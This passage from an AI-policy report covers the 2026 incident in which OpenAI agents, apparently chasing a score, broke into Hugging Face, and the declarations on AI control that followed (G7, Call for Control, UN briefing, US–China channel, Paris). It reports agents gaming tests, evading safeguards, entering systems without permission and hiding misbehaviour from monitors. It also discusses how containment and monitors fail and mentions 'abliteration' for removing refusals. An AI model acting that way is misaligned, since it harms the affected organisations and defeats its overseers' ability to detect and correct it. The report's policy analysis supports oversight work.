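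This criticism weakens METR's claim that the agents mostly wanted to understand the scorer, since that claim depends at least partly on what their notes meant. It has less bearing on the count of agents that joined the attack, which doesn't rely on interpreting the notes.

Tucker and colleagues are right that responsibility lies with the company, and that calling the model misaligned must not become an excuse. They want to rely mainly on corporate liability, which has the advantage that a court can make a company pay for a break-in without settling the odds of human extinction. Liability works less well for the largest harms. The UN panel noted that some losses might be too large for a single firm to cover, and the threat of damages cannot fully deter a company from risking a loss far greater than everything it owns.

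Their claim that the system did not fail is less convincing. OpenAI did not want its agents to attack another company, and agents that do so whenever it raises their score are misaligned in the ordinary sense of the word. Bad containment and bad training can both be to blame, as the UN panel accepted. It called neglected cybersecurity the "default interpretation and immediate lesson" of the incident, but it was more concerned that current training methods can give agents unintended goals and lead them to knowingly break safety rules and hide what they have done.

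Both sides would therefore tell OpenAI to build better containment. They disagree about whether good engineering will keep working as models improve. Unlike a bridge, a model can look for weaknesses in the structure meant to hold it. Security engineers are used to opponents who do this, but not to thousands of them working at once inside the system, possibly with more skill than the people who designed its defenses. If containment improves faster than the models' ability to defeat it, July was a hard lesson in security. Otherwise the danger is real, though Christiano's three years may be too long or too short.

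Tucker and colleagues blame the cheating on a lack of legitimate options. Researchers could test this by giving agents tasks that they can solve honestly and seeing whether they still cheat. If the cheating nearly disappeared, the design of the test would look like the main cause. The engineering view would be much harder to defend if agents escaped from containment that independent security specialists had approved, or kept going after being ordered to stop when no score was at stake.

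People who fear an AI takeover should become less worried if much stronger agents spent a year or two in well-inspected containment without escaping, and if changes in training reduced cheating even when models did not recognise that they were being tested. A year without detected incidents would not be enough on its own, because agents that had learned to hide their misbehaviour would also produce one. Methods for distinguishing well-behaved agents from those hiding misbehaviour are immature, and the *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), an international list of research priorities for AI safety, lists assessing loss-of-control risk under its own heading.

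A developer can check its monitors by planting violations and counting how many they catch. If they catch 90 of 100 planted violations and report nine real ones in a year, the developer should expect that they missed about one more, or several if its models hide violations better than the testers do.

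## June to November 2026: new declarations on control

From June to November 2026, governments produced several new texts on frontier AI. In some of them they named the dangers more plainly than at any summit since Seoul, but they did so in small groups. The declaration agreed in New Delhi in February had not contained the word "risk". Agents from OpenAI then broke into Hugging Face, and in September heads of government signed a text about AI systems that had already entered computers without permission. Only one agreement had the support of both the United States and China, and the two governments did not specify which dangers it covered.

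### One paragraph at Evian

The G7 leaders met in Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June, just after the US government had barred foreigners from two of Anthropic's models. At the close, Macron listed nine statements that the leaders had adopted unanimously, on subjects including cancer, Ebola, migrant smuggling and children's safety online (*Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron, President of the Republic*, 2026). None was about frontier AI, which the leaders addressed in a single paragraph of the G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026).

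They asked finance ministers and central bank governors to "further discuss" the opportunities and potential risks of AI, including in the financial sector, and to consider its effects on productivity and jobs. This request did not commit anyone to a result. They also asked a G7 group of cyber experts to share more information and identify best practices "as appropriate", a qualification that also appears in the Bletchley Declaration. They did not mention weapons or loss of control. Finance officials were a sensible choice for part of the work, since banks have good reason to fear models that find flaws in their software.

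The United States agreed to this paragraph, and Egypt, Kenya and South Korea supported the statement. India and Brazil also took part in the summit but are not listed as supporters of the statement.

The G7 leaders discussed more than they wrote down. Bitter (2026) notes in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* that the heads of several AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, joined the leaders in a working session for the first time. Macron said afterwards that frontier models must not fall "into the hands of authoritarian regimes", and that several democracies would build a platform to set common standards. Bitter points out that a framework without China has a doubtful claim to universal legitimacy.

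China's absence matters if the G7 countries are worried about a model that nobody can stop, because they need every country able to build one to take part. But if they are worried that a rival will steal a model, excluding that rival makes sense.

### Twenty states call for control

Finland and Norway led the group behind *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of the Republic of Finland published on 21 September, as leaders gathered in New York for the UN General Assembly. The signatories wrote that they had seen "capable AI systems circumventing testing safeguards", exploiting vulnerabilities and gaining unauthorised access to real systems. In the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, governments had written only of the "potential for" harm.

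They called the risks "serious", the lower end of the Bletchley range, and did not use "catastrophic" or the Seoul ministers' word, "severe". They did not mention biological weapons, chemical weapons or any other deliberate misuse. Their concern was that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control", which is close to the Seoul clause on evading oversight but does not define evasion.

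The signatories asked companies to adopt safety protocols with "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and to give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They asked governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious safety incidents and make sure that countries in every region could obtain trusted evaluations. They also asked UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed".

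The last phrase assumes that someone has set the thresholds. The Call sets none itself and names no ability, test or body for setting them. Nineteen months after the Seoul ministers' deadline for threshold proposals, governments still had not agreed on any threshold, but leaders were planning what to do when a model crossed one.

Three weeks earlier, OpenAI had announced that its Astra model met the company's top threshold for cybersecurity. If the institution had existed and used the companies' own thresholds, states would have met that week. With a stricter threshold, they might not have met at all. If the institution had relied on its own tests, OpenAI would first have had to give it access to the model.

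The idea is more practical than it may sound because the consequence is only a meeting. Heim and Koessler argued in 2024 that governments should attach only light, reversible duties to crude measures. A flawed test that brought 20 diplomats to Geneva unnecessarily would do little harm, but it would be a poor basis for closing a company.

The Call has 22 signatories from 20 states and the European Commission, including both Finland's president and its prime minister. The Future of Life Institute counted 22 countries. The other states include Germany, Spain, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa, Kazakhstan, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates, and the Call remains open to more signatories.

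The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India did not sign. The United States and China control most of the world's AI computing infrastructure, so most of the governments asking for control were not in a position to exercise it. The signatories' influence comes from their markets. The European Commission can fine developers under the AI Act, so its president's signature probably gives the Call more influence than several of the national signatures do.

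Australia had a direct interest in shared incident reporting. Two days after signing, its prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed government health statistics. OpenAI said the intrusion had happened in June, about three months earlier, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, and that it had no evidence of access to individual patients' records.

### The companies address the Security Council

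France held the presidency of the UN Security Council in September and convened a meeting of ministers on the 23rd. According to the Center on International Cooperation, this was the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of control. France argued that AI falls within the Council's mandate for international peace and security because it makes cyber, biological and chemical expertise, which has both peaceful and harmful uses, easier to obtain.

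Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) summarises what four invited experts and executives told the Council. Yoshua Bengio named catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control as threats. People who briefed governments were therefore still using the word "catastrophic", even as governments left it out of the texts they signed. Bengio also asked for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared way to report one.

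Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that badly managed AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole", as quoted in BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). He mainly proposed that countries begin with narrow agreements that all of them could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention already forbids its members from developing them by any method, so a new ban would add something only if it also placed duties on companies or let states check each other's compliance. Amodei did propose systems for verifying commitments, which would be harder to achieve than a ban.

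Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for common standards for measuring what models can do, and for a fast way to classify and report incidents. He said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can keep them safe. He spoke two months after OpenAI's agents attacked the company run by the next speaker.

That speaker was Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, who drew a different lesson from the attack. He suggested requiring companies to share full "traces", the complete records of what their agents did. He thought the greatest danger was the gap between those with powerful AI and those without it, and he warned against basing decisions on science-fiction imagery and fear. Full traces would have helped Hugging Face find out whose agents were in its systems. But other attackers could also learn from them how the break-in worked, so companies would probably need to share some of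 them privately.

The meeting was a briefing, a format for hearing speakers and stating positions. The members do not appear to have agreed a joint text, and would have struggled to do so. Michael Kratsios, speaking for the United States, said that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The United States and China can each veto a resolution, so any binding rule from the Council would need both to accept it. The 178 UN members outside the Council would have no vote.

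### An incident channel without a trigger

Xi Jinping began a state visit to Washington on the day the Council met. President Trump and Xi had agreed in May that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that their negotiators also discussed AI during trade consultations shortly before the visit. The visit ended on 25 September and produced both a regular dialogue about AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

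The two governments described the forum and the channel in nearly identical sentences, with one large difference in wording. The White House called the forum a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said the channel was for "SI incidents", while the Chinese government wrote "AI" in both places, according to the statements quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said the two leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

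Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people. If the American version uses the word that way, an American official could decide that a break-in by an ordinary model was outside the agreement, while a Chinese official expected a call. If the American term is just a new name for AI, the two versions mean the same thing.

The larger gap is the lack of a public definition of a reportable incident. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had publicly said what counts as one, who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert. It cited Christopher LaRoche's argument in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that, without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

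Suppose AI agents from an American laboratory escape a test and enter the control system of a Chinese city's water company. Chinese engineers would see an intrusion from American servers, and the obvious suspect would be American intelligence. A call from the US government within an hour could prevent a dangerous response, but a hotline between the two governments will be too slow if the laboratory takes a week to tell its own government what happened. In July, OpenAI took days to acknowledge its part in the Hugging Face attack.

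The governments could agree to call when an AI system causes damage abroad, when it enters a foreign network without permission, or when its developer cannot stop it. Damage is the easiest to prove but comes too late. A developer's inability to stop its system gives the earliest warning of the worst cases, but the developer would have to admit to it. Unauthorised entry is probably the best place to start, because both sides could recognise it and neither would have to explain how its models work. However, each government would have to distinguish an accident from its own spying, which neither would want to discuss.

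The channel still has some use despite these weaknesses. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an emergency. Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contact and crisis management suggested an effort to make stability more durable, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Chatham House had asked for private channels of this kind in March, and the two governments agreed to one within seven months.

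### Whether the November exchange happened

China said that the next exchange would take place "in November", and the White House said "by November". As of 17 November, the governments had not announced a date. Two days later, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen during a summit of Asia-Pacific countries, and AI was on their agenda.

BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that Trump and Xi agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. Trump said they discussed superintelligence without specifically defining it. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

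The leaders exchanged views on AI in November, but it is unclear whether the dialogue they created in September has met. Neither government appears to have announced a separate session of officials by early December. Such a session matters because officials have to decide what the guardrails are, even when presidents agree that guardrails are a good idea. Bessent had said he expected the November talks to cover checks on advanced systems before release, human authority over consequential decisions, and incident alerts. Of these, only human authority has a reported result.

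The agreement Bessent described covers military decisions in general, so it is potentially wider than the November 2024 statement in which Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But "involved" is a weaker word than "control". For example, an officer who approves 200 targets an hour that a model has chosen is involved in each decision but controls few of them.

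### The G7 digital ministers name the dangers

At Evian, Macron had expected ministers to finish the G7's work on AI standards in September. The digital ministers met online on 20 October, and France, as chair, issued a chair's statement. Because the chair writes such a statement to record the discussion, it commits the participants to less than a text they adopt together.

The chair's statement from the G7 digital ministers' meeting described the dangers much more fully than the text the leaders had accepted in June. *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese report on the meeting, lists two groups of dangers. The first is cybersecurity problems and unintended behaviour that could lead to loss of control. The second is malicious people using models for cyberattacks or to develop chemical, biological and radiological capabilities. Unlike the Seoul ministers' list, this one includes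 cyberattacks and radiological weapons. The United States took part in the discussion that led to it.

The ministers discussed measures that developers could take at every stage, including before release, and saw a need to coordinate the sharing of information about incidents. The main organisational idea was a dedicated high-level group to connect the G7's four existing channels for digital policy, cybersecurity agencies, financial supervisors and foreign ministries, since a model's attack on a bank, for example, could concern all four. The ministers left the group as an option and preferred to draw on existing bodies such as the OECD and the international network of AI institutes.

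China was absent, as it is from every G7 meeting. India, Brazil, Egypt, Kenya and South Korea joined only a separate discussion about protecting children online. South Korea's exclusion from the AI discussion is hard to justify on grounds of expertise, since it had co-hosted the Seoul summit and had a law on frontier AI in force.

### The Paris Declaration

On 9 November, Macron brought governments and companies together in Paris. The French presidency (the Élysée) published the resulting text as *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists the signatories. The 2026 text differs from the statement that Britain and the United States refused to sign in Paris in February 2025.

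The signatories named "dangerous misuse, including in the cyber and CBRN domains", and risks from growing autonomy or misalignment, "including loss of control". These are the three main scenarios that officials had prepared for Bletchley, and the signatories stated them more directly than governments had in 2023. They wrote of "serious harm" and "large-scale damages" rather than using the word "catastrophic", and gave no figure or probability for either.

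The signatories made commitments in three areas. The first is a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which might hold test methods and risk assessments. This could be the most useful part, because two companies' results are hard to compare when each designs its own test.

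The second is accountability. The signatories promised "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" that national authorities have set or recognised, with independent evaluation. Such standards exist in law for companies in the EU. But four of the companies that signed (Anthropic, Hugging Face, Microsoft and OpenAI) are American, and the promise means little for them in the United States because Congress has set no safety standards for frontier models.

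In Paris, the developers also promised mechanisms to shut down models "within their control, including during training and internal use". The mention of internal use is a clear improvement, since the agents in July were not running in a product on sale. However, the developers did not say when they would use these mechanisms, whereas in Seoul companies had promised to stop if they could not keep a model's risk below their thresholds. Shutdown mechanisms are also of little use if nobody notices the problem, as happened in July, yet the developers only "recognize the importance" of real-time monitoring, which is weaker than a promise.

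The phrase "within their control" also leaves out downloaded copies of open-weight models. The companies acknowledged the related danger of "abliteration", a way of editing a model so that it stops refusing requests. They agreed it was important to address this while preserving the benefits of open models, but did not say how.

The third area is information sharing. Governments promised secure channels for whistleblowers, and all the signatories supported better reporting of serious cyber incidents, "AI control incidents" and earlier warning signs. An AI's escape that caused no harm could count as a control incident or a warning sign.

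The Paris signatories cited the Call for Control as part of their groundwork, and five of the nine governments had signed it. But the Paris signatories softened several of its requests.

| Subject | Call for Control, September | Paris Declaration, November |
|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluation | Qualified evaluators to get "sufficient access" | Developers to support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
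| Incidents | Shared reporting | Recognition of the value of stronger reporting |
| International body | States to explore creating an institution | States and companies to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help" |
| Thresholds | States to meet when a model crosses one | Not mentioned |

The softer wording may have been necessary to get companies to sign. Nobody had asked OpenAI to agree to anything in September, but in November its chief executive signed a promise about shutdowns on the company's behalf. The value of this compromise depends on whether the signatories build the common framework, for which they set no deadline.

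### Who stayed away from Paris

The nine governments were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. For the United Kingdom, the Declaration paid the attention to national security that the Paris text of February 2025 had lacked.

Nine is still few compared with the turnout at Bletchley or Seoul. Germany, Spain, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa had signed the Call but are not on the Paris list. The European Commission and India, the previous summit's host, are also missing.

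Besides the four American firms, the signatories were Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Mistral and Synthesia. Google, Meta and xAI are not listed, although all three signed the Seoul commitments. No Chinese developer signed, although Zhipu had signed in Seoul. If Google's test results never reach the shared repository, nobody can use it to compare Google's models with OpenAI's. A company may also fear that disclosing a dangerous capability will lose it customers to a competitor that does not disclose. Signing also does not guarantee that a company will keep its commitments. As of June, Mistral had not published the safety framework it promised in Seoul.

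Across the six months, governments were most specific about the dangers when the group was small or the text committed them to little.

| Text or agreement | Harms named | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evian growth statement, 17 June | Unspecified risks from AI, including to finance | Yes | No |
| Call for Control, 21 September | AI systems that evade safeguards and break into other systems | No | No |
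| US–China dialogue and channel, 25 September | "Risks" and "incidents", unspecified | Yes | Yes |
| G7 digital ministers' chair's statement, 20 October | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological and radiological misuse; loss of control | Took part | No |
| Paris Declaration, 9 November | Cyber and CBRN misuse; loss of control | No | No |

### Whether to create an international institution

The 20 states behind the Call have the strongest practical reasons to want an institution. Most of them have no leading AI company and few people able to test a frontier model. They learn about a danger when a developer or the American government chooses to tell them. In June they learned that the American government could also cut off their access to a model overnight. An institution with its own testers would give countries like Moldova and Kenya information they cannot produce themselves.

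The American government rejects any international scheme to govern AI. Trump said so in his speech to the General Assembly on 22 September, and Kratsios repeated the point in the Security Council the next day. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Trump again opposed global rules in Shenzhen in November, on the day he discussed guardrails with Xi.

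These positions are more consistent than they look, because a hotline leaves each government free to decide what to do after the call, while an institution might one day tell American companies what they may build. The objection has some merit. Most members of such a body would have no frontier developers of their own, so a strict rule would burden them little, and some might use it to slow a competitor. The objection is weaker against the Call as written, because the signatories asked for an institution that sets standards, enables verification and convenes states, not one that could forbid a model.

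China presents itself as the more cooperative power. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Xi, speaking in Shenzhen, called for China and the United States to address AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang had proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, for which China offered Shanghai as the headquarters. Yet China did not sign the Call, and it has not said why. One guess is that it prefers an institution that it has designed and hosts. Another is that it objects to verification, since Chatham House judged that China could not accept outsiders examining its models. A government can sincerely favour cooperation and still refuse inspection, but other countries would need inspection to rely on its word.

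Japan has its own reason to prefer existing bodies. According to the Japanese report on the October meeting, a new institution would start a contest over its design and leadership, while building on current work keeps a place for the Hiroshima process, which Japan launched in 2023. By October 2026, 31 organisations had published voluntary reports under that process, up from 19 in its first round. Voluntary reporting takes little effort, but it relies on companies to describe themselves.

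The three functions in the Call need very different amounts of agreement. Countries can write standards without the United States or China, because companies that want to sell in the participating countries will take the standards into account. Countries could also convene meetings without those two, although a meeting about an American model would achieve less if no Americans attended. Verification requires the cooperation of the country where the developer keeps the model, unless the developer cooperates voluntarily, as Anthropic and OpenAI have done with Britain's AI institute. States that wanted an early result could therefore start with convening, agree on two or three published tests as triggers, and leave verification for later.

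Campaigners consider all of this too slow. In *Statement*, written for the Future of Life Institute, Aguirre (2026) welcomed calls for coordination but said that the situation "requires practical solutions". He wanted every country to license AI systems before development and again before release, make executives criminally liable for significant harm, halt work on recursive self-improvement and bar companies that fail basic safety requirements from its market. The main advantage of these measures is that a government can pass them into law now, without a new institution or an agreement between the United States and China, which may take years.

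Excluding a company from the market is the most powerful of Aguirre's proposals and the hardest for one country to use alone. A small country that barred the leading American models would do little to protect its citizens, since agents that escape from a laboratory abroad can still reach its computers. Its banks and hospitals would also lose the best tools for finding flaws in their own software. If the EU, Britain, Canada and Japan imposed the same conditions together, developers would have much more to lose by refusing. Those governments would have to agree on the conditions, including the thresholds they left out in September and November.
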